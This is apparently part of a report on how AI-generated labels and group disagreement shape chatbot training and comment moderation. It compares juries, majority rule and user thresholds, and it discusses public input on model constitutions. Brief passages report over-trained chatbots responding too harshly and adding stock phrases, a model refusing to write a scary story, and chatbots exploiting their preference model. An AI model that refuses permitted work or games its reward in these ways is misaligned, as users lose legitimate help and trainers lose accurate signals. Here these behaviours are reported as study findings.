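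| Version | Imitation | Preferences | Checkable rewards | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think version lost most of its variety before it saw any preference labels, so AI labels can't have caused that loss. AI-written text could have caused it, because Think's example answers came from only two other models. On PRISM, which includes contested topics, Think's variety fell by 78%. The Instruct version learned from a broader mix of examples and lost less at this stage, but the two are hard to compare because Instruct was built on the already narrowed Think model. Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Both versions wrote less varied stories than the original model, but a judge preferred their stories more than 97% of the time.

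*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that training a model to imitate examples can raise or lower the variety of its answers toward that of the examples. Jo trained a small Llama model on the full spread of Americans' answers to survey questions. On questions it had not seen, the average distance between its answers and people's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. As a side effect, similar training on answers from the game show *Family Feud* made the model lose its creative abilities.

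None of these experiments isolates the effect of AI labels. *RLTHF* (2025) comes closer by training models on either AI or human preference labels. On Anthropic's data, the model trained on AI labels had a win rate of 49.2%, compared with 55.7% for the one trained on human labels. On a set of summaries, the gap was one point. These win rates measure how good the answers are, so they don't show how many views the answers represent.

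### Repeated self-labeling

Anthropic's models now help produce training data for their successors. If a trained model is more one-sided than the labels it learned from, and then labels the next model's data, the effect could compound. Suppose people split 60/40 over the two pension jokes, each round of training squares the odds, and each new round's labels have the same split as the model trained in the round before. The split becomes 69/31 after one round, 84/16 after two, and 96/4 after three.

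Human ratings would slow this down. If half the labels in every round came from people who still split 60/40, the share favoring the forms joke would level off at 90% instead of approaching 100%. The training method would still exaggerate the 60% majority.

The example holds only if a model's judgments of jokes become as one-sided as the jokes it tells, which may not be true. Developers could also break the chain by starting each generation from a fresh model, revising the written principles or testing the labels against people's ratings.

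*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) offers another reason to expect compounding. It argues that people's errors average out over many labels, while an AI's consistent bias remains and can grow over successive rounds. But people can share a bias too, and the survey supports its claim with a formula, not an experiment. Karouzos and colleagues cite a related finding by Shumailov and colleagues that models trained repeatedly on AI-generated data gradually lose the rarer kinds of output. That research studied generated data in general, so it doesn't show how quickly labels alone would have the same effect.

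Even one round of training on AI labels can go too far. Bai and colleagues found that when Anthropic's 2022 chatbot was trained on them for too long, it could respond too harshly to harmful prompts and add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to prompts written to provoke it. Chatbots trained too long on human labels can also learn to exploit their preference model, so this example doesn't show that AI labels are worse.

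### An experiment to separate the causes

To find out how much AI labels contribute, a developer could train the same chatbot several times and change only the labels:

1. **Comparisons.** Collect several thousand pairs of replies to contested requests, plus some on which nearly everyone agrees. Write the replies to express different values, so that raters have something to disagree about. Have at least 20 people from each relevant group judge every pair.

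2. **Labels.** Make three versions of the training data. The first gives the full share of people who preferred each reply, the second only the majority's choice, and the third the AI's choice. A fourth version could use an AI's estimate of the human share, like those that Amin and colleagues tested.

3. **Training.** Use the same starting model, pairs, number of steps and penalty for every version. Repeat each run a few times to see how much the results vary by chance. Then do it all again with a penalty weight close to 1.

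4. **Tests.** Ask each chatbot new contested questions many times, and measure the distance between its answers and those of each group of people. Check the quality of its answers and how often it gives replies that nearly everyone considers harmful.

5. **Later rounds.** Let the chatbot trained on AI labels label the data for its successor, and repeat this three times.

The second penalty weight is essential. At 0.1, training on the full human shares should produce a 98/2 split on the pension jokes, and training on majority labels should produce a split even closer to 100/0. A developer who tested only that setting could wrongly conclude that the choice of labels hardly matters, because the training method would have hidden the difference.

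A version for filters would be much cheaper, because Goyal and colleagues have published all 382,500 of their ratings. A researcher would only need to add AI labels for the 25,500 comments and train one classifier on each kind of label.

If the chatbots trained on majority and AI labels give similar answers, the AI has added little to the loss caused by majority voting. If their answers differ mainly on jokes about one group, the AI's judgments are the likely cause, and the developer should collect more ratings from that group. If every chatbot's range of answers narrows equally at the usual penalty but not at the higher one, better labels won't help until the developer changes the training method.

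## Making a decision when raters disagree

A site can record that 48% of its readers would call a joke toxic, but it still has to show the joke or hide it. That decision can depend heavily on the site's rule for handling disagreement, as two of the four comments used earlier to compare AI labels show. Group A makes up 70% of the raters and group B makes up 30%. The joke about group B is called toxic by 30% of A and 90% of B, while the political jibe is called toxic by 40% of each group. This example assumes that everyone who calls a comment toxic wants it removed, though in practice many people don't.

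| Rule | Joke about group B | Political jibe |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all raters | 48%: keep | 40%: keep |
| Jury drawn half from each group | 60%: remove | 40%: keep |
| Remove if most of any group calls it toxic | 90% of B: remove | 40% of each: keep |
| Count only the people it targets | 90%: remove | Needs ratings from the party's voters |
| Hide above a level each user sets | Hidden from users who set it below 48% | Hidden from users who set it below 40% |
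| Send to people if 35–65% call it toxic | Send | Send |

### Majority rule

Majority rule takes little effort, is easy to explain, and leaves the fewest people unhappy with each decision. Coyne adds that people often think a majority vote gives even the losers a reason to comply, particularly when they may win votes on other issues. The 40% who object to the jibe come from both groups, so many of them may be in the majority on the next comment. But if the same split recurs on jokes about group B, its members will lose every time, and the argument for accepting the result becomes much weaker.

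### A chosen jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a platform decide whose predicted votes count. Someone fills 12 seats by describing the jurors, for example six women and six men. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description and uses the median jury's result.

Drawing many juries matters because a single jury's decision depends on who happens to be picked. A jury with six people from each group would vote to remove the joke about 70% of the time, keep it 10% of the time and tie otherwise. It would also remove the jibe 16% of the time, although most people in both groups would keep it.

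Gordon and colleagues asked moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch what mix of race, gender and politics they would choose for a 12-seat jury. In the 16 usable juries, the share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times the share of non-white raters in the training data, where 74% of raters were white. Most of the moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to groups targeted in the sample comments. The form may also have influenced their choices, because it listed seven racial categories, and spreading 12 seats evenly over them produces a mostly non-white jury.

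On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions. The reversals were on more divisive comments, where two random raters disagreed 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest. But even for panels that simply mirrored the dataset, the jury system's predictions were off by 0.27 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. Some of the reversals therefore probably came from better predictions and not from the choice of jurors.

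The jury's makeup can change the decision on one comment and have no effect on another. Group B's proportional share of 12 seats is 3.6. If it gets four seats, the expected vote on the joke is exactly 50%, and if it gets five, the joke is removed. No division of seats changes the result for the jibe. Gordon and colleagues' system can search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. A platform could use this to find which of its removals depend on one or two seats.

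Choosing a jury makes the value judgment visible, but someone still has to make it. Gordon and colleagues warn that a platform could choose a prejudiced jury or use the jury to avoid blame for its own policy.

### Protecting the worst-served group

A small group can't be outvoted if the platform removes every comment that most members of at least one group call toxic. But adding groups can only make removal more likely. Suppose the platform checks 12 groups with 20 raters each, and 40% of every group would call the jibe toxic. The chance that at least 11 of the 20 raters in at least one group call it toxic is about 80%, so the jibe would probably be removed because of sampling error alone.

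A more balanced version looks at the group each decision would displease most and picks the decision that displeases a smaller share of that group. Keeping the joke displeases 90% of group B and removing it displeases 70% of group A, so the joke is still removed. But if only 5% of A and 55% of B found a joke toxic, the first rule would remove it, even though that displeases 95% of A and keeping it displeases 55% of B. The balanced version would keep it, which seems the better decision unless the harm to group B is unusually serious.

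### More weight for the people targeted

Coyne thinks giving a minority's ratings extra weight can make sense when raters provide evidence or hold authority, but probably not when they only extend the designers' judgment. For the joke, counting each rating from group B as 1.2 ratings is enough to raise the toxic share from 48% to just over 50%.

Giving more weight to ratings from the people a comment targets works better for coded insults than for a jibe at a party's voters, who could use the extra weight to suppress criticism. The platform also has to identify the target, and software makes mistakes when doing this.

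Giving a group's ratings extra weight can also harm members who disagree with the majority. One in ten members of group B doesn't find the joke toxic, and one of them may have written it. If the platform removes the joke on the group's behalf, it sides with the majority against that member. This is a practical problem for reclaimed slurs, since Chance and colleagues found little agreement about them within the communities they target. A platform that gives a group more weight should publish how its members' ratings split and let authors explain the context on appeal.

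### Thresholds set by users and communities

A platform can let users choose what to filter instead of making one decision for everyone. Someone who hides everything that at least 45% of readers find toxic would see the jibe but not the joke. A member of group B could filter by group B's ratings instead. This works for content that is mainly unpleasant to read. It does little about a joke that encourages others to despise group B, because the people most likely to enjoy the joke will leave it visible. User filters are also inadequate for threats and for posts that publish someone's address.

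Most users will probably never change the setting, so the platform still has to choose a good default. OpenAI makes a similar point about chatbots in *Collective alignment* (2025). It doubts that one set of behaviors will ever suit everyone and offers personalization, but it thinks the defaults are powerful enough to need public input.

Communities can also set their own rules. Gordon and colleagues imagine the founder of a news-sharing site testing juries with her users. They agree to reserve four of the 12 seats for members of the group that an article's news category concerns. If the other eight seats followed the proportions of our pool, the expected vote to remove the joke would be 62%. The founder first runs the system without showing users its predictions, then uses it only to decide which comments moderators should see first. That is a sensible way to introduce any of these rules.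 Still, the majority in a community can ignore the minority, just as it can on a platform, and members will find it hard to leave if everyone they know is there.

### Sending contested comments to people

A review band of 35% to 65% sends both comments to people. How those people review them matters more than the band. If one randomly chosen moderator votes on the joke, it has a 48% chance of coming down, close to a coin toss. Reviewers need something the original raters lacked, such as the rest of the conversation, time to discuss the comment, or the authority to set a precedent for similar ones.

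If a platform reviews comments only when the overall share of toxic ratings falls within a set band, it can also miss the comments that divide groups most. Suppose 70% of raters are in group A and 30% are in group B. If 10% of group A and 90% of group B find a comment toxic, the overall share is 34%, which is outside the band, so no one reviews the comment. The platform should also send a comment to review when the gap between groups is large.

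All of this assumes that the platform knows the shares. Many systems instead send people the items on which the AI is least confident. *From Selection to Generation* (2025) describes one in which a model writes labels with explanations, a second program scores their quality, and people redo some of the lowest-scoring labels. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), on labeling historical documents, cites savings of 50% to 96% from having people relabel only low-confidence items. A platform with many contested comments should expect to save less, because more of its comments need human rating and each of those needs several raters.

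In their study of German TikTok comments, Hakimi and colleagues paid about 8.3 cents per human label and 0.1 cents per label from GPT-5.2. Human labels for 3,800 comments cost $316, while AI labels for the whole collection cost $28. With three of the four language models they used as a base, the classifier trained on the larger AI-labeled set matched people's majority labels better than the one trained on human labels.

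Careful review uses up much of the saving. At these prices, AI labels for 1,000 comments cost $1. If 50 of the comments fall in the review band and 20 people rate each one, the review adds $83, the same as the cost of having one person label all 1,000. The review may still be the better use of the money, since a single rating per comment can't show which comments are contested.

Low confidence is also a poor guide to which comments need review. Classifiers trained on human labels were more than 90% confident in 2% to 14% of their mistakes. The range was 11% to 30% for classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% for those trained on Qwen3.5's. A platform that switches to AI labels and keeps the same confidence threshold for review will therefore catch a smaller proportion of its classifier's errors.

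One comment in the study combined a line about accepting people as they are with the word "Leitkultur", which implies that immigrants should assimilate, and an emoji that signals sarcasm. The comment could be mocking either assimilation or tolerance. Classifiers trained on human, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 labels all predicted the reading that most raters had rejected, with confidence of 0.88 to 0.94, and none of them would have sent the comment to a person.

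The choice of AI also affects which topics lose comments. Both models flagged comments about border control as hostile more often than people did, by 49 and 55 percentage points. On 22 comments rejecting immigrants, GPT-5.2 flagged the same share as people, while Qwen3.5 flagged 36 points more. It may be safer to have people rate every comment on a contested topic. Pairs of raters agreed only 56% to 69% of the time on the most contested topics, but over 90% of the time on clear ones.

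Classifiers trained on human labels for the comments they had been least sure of did not reliably beat classifiers trained on a random selection. The researchers had already narrowed the collection to comments about immigration, so choosing comments by low confidence might help more with an unsorted collection.

Reviewers shouldn't see the AI's label before they decide. *Double Triangle Annotation* cites research from 2025 in which seeing AI labels made people more confident but no faster, and moved their answers closer to the AI's. The paper's own method sends people the items on which independent models disagree and shows them both answers. That reduces the influence of a single suggestion, but it can't find comments that people disagree about but the models label the same way.

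### Public input on the principles

People can also take part earlier, by choosing the rules a model applies. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. The two organizations recruited 1,002 American adults who had heard of generative AI and whose mix of ages, genders, incomes and regions matched the country's. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot on Polis, a website for large-scale deliberation, and voted on each other's proposals. They cast 38,252 votes on the 275 statements left after the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries.

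Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their votes. The researchers then ranked each statement by what they call group-aware consensus:

consensus = share of group 1 who agree × share of group 2 who agree

A statement that one group rejects scores close to 0, which protects that group from being outvoted. The researchers took statements from the top of the ranking until they had as many ideas as Anthropic's existing constitution, which put the cutoff at 0.723. They then trained one model on the resulting constitution and another on Anthropic's.

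The method also removes the questions that divide people. Suppose the two opinion groups were A and B, and their votes on a rule matched their ratings of the joke. "Remove jokes like this" would score 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, and "Allow jokes like this" would score 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07. Neither would enter the constitution. This happened to a real pair of statements, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. The public constitution contains neither, so it gives the model no guidance on which should take priority.

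Caputo objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus addresses this objection only for groups that the software detects. If a minority makes up 10% of each of two opinion groups and rejects a rule that everyone else supports, the rule scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and passes.

The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the other model on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and scored about the same in math and language. One principle favored the "least scary" response, and this model refused to write a very scary story about death that the other model wrote. Another principle favored responses that acknowledge more than one correct answer, so participants agreed that a chatbot should recognize some disagreement.

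But another principle reads "Choose the response that is least toxic," which leaves the model to interpret the public's word "toxic" for each joke. Huang and colleagues also left the model to weigh principles against each other, and they write that such trade-offs need much more human input. The exercise therefore gives people some authority over the rules but doesn't show how they would apply them to a disputed comment.

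OpenAI started from particular cases instead. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

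The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that another model could read it differently, and that training on human preferences had probably influenced the one it used. OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into changes to the Spec and deferred or rejected others. It concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left disagreement among them to future research. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. *Our approach to the Model Spec* reports that OpenAI is still investing in public feedback of this kind.

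*Beyond Preferences* (2026) tries to record more of what people think by basing a constitution on their reasons and values. Survey participants strongly preferred this constitution to one produced by an earlier method, but the resulting models scored about the same on benchmarks. People's approval of a constitution therefore seems to be weak evidence of how a model will behave.

Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, come closest to writing disagreement into the rules. They propose marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined (deliberately left open). A contested provision has a main wording and one or more minority wordings of equal standing, with a record of who supports each and why. The same committee drafts them all, so that the minority wordings aren't badly written. A later committee can adopt a minority wording, and an auditor can check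 whether one group always loses.

To count as contested, a disagreement must persist after informed discussion, concern values rather than facts, and divide people by social group. A rule about the joke might well qualify. A rule about the jibe would not, because although 40% of people object to the jibe, groups A and B object at the same rate. Requiring a split between social groups stops individuals from contesting everything, but it also excludes disagreements that don't follow any group the committee recognizes.

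Beltoft and colleagues leave open what a model should do with a contested provision. The model could present both views, follow the main wording by default, or pass the case to a person. A filter can't present both views of whether to hide a comment, so it would still need one of the rules in the table.

A developer can test how the model interprets any set of principles. It could show the people who wrote "least toxic" a few hundred of the model's decisions and ask whether those decisions match what they meant. Where the writers disagree with each other, either the wording needs revising or the principle itself is contested.

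### Tokenism, organized groups and privacy

Public participation can be a formality. Beltoft and colleagues use the planner Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of participation, where "tokenism" means consulting people without any duty to act on their answers. They say most public input in their own process would be at that level, while a committee of developers and citizens would hold the real power. Consultation can still be useful, but a developer should state beforehand which decisions must follow the public's answers.

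Open participation also attracts organized groups. Beltoft and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens and a 50-seat committee, half of it developers. When hostile citizens proposed harmful rules, the process held up reliably until they made up more than 55% of the population. When they instead flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, it held up until they reached 80%, but genuine disagreements were left in the queue. Averaged over every level of hostility, the committee recognized only 46% of genuine disagreements under flooding, compared with 83% when hostile citizens proposed harmful rules. Even with no hostile citizens, the committee ended with a backlog of 465 items.

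These thresholds are probably optimistic for contested harms. The simulation assumes that every rule is either harmful or not, that honest members can usually tell which, and that developers are always honest. Giving developers three-quarters of the seats made the process almost immune to attack but left the public with little power. A developer may struggle to tell an organized attack from a minority that cares a great deal when the content is contested.

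A jury system may require raters to disclose their sexual orientation, religion or politics, and Gordon and colleagues warn that attackers could recover such details by linking datasets. Raters with a rare combination of traits are the easiest to identify, and they are often the people whose views the panel most needs. Developers should tell raters about this risk before they answer, publish figures only for groups above a minimum size, and give outside researchers supervised access to the individual ratings.

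Most alternatives to a uniform rule make enforcement less consistent. If the jury depends on an article's news category, the same joke can stay up under a political story and come down under one about group B. A platform can defend that difference if users can look up the rule. Differences between moderators are harder to defend, but the platform can prevent them by recording each reviewed decision and applying it to later copies in the same context until someone appeals.

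### What a developer should publish

Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the composition of any jury and letting the public try out different ones. Beltoft and colleagues want a constitution to state who wrote it, for whom, and why each provision is there, and they want every revision to be visible. The same applies to labels, whether they come from people or an AI. The table lists suggested disclosures, with invented entries for a site that has to decide about the joke.

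| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| What the label records | "Whether readers find a comment toxic, not whether it breaks a rule" |
| Who or what produced it | "AI labels for 97% of comments, human ratings for 3%", with the model's version and full instructions |
| Who chose the principles | "Staff wrote 12; a panel of 300 users wrote 8. We rejected 5 of the panel's proposals, for these reasons" |
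| How shares become decisions | "A jury drawn half from each group; we remove comments above 50%" |
| What other rules would do | "Majority rule would reverse 4% of our removals, mostly jokes about group B" |
| What people review | "Comments between 35% and 65%, or with a gap of 40 points between groups; reviewers don't see the AI's label" |
| What changed | "We replaced the labeling model in March; removals of comments about border control rose by a fifth" |

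Users whose comments are removed also need a short version. For the joke, it could read: "An AI estimated that 48% of readers, including 90% of group B, would find this comment toxic. Our rule gives both groups equal weight, so we removed it. You can ask a person to review it."
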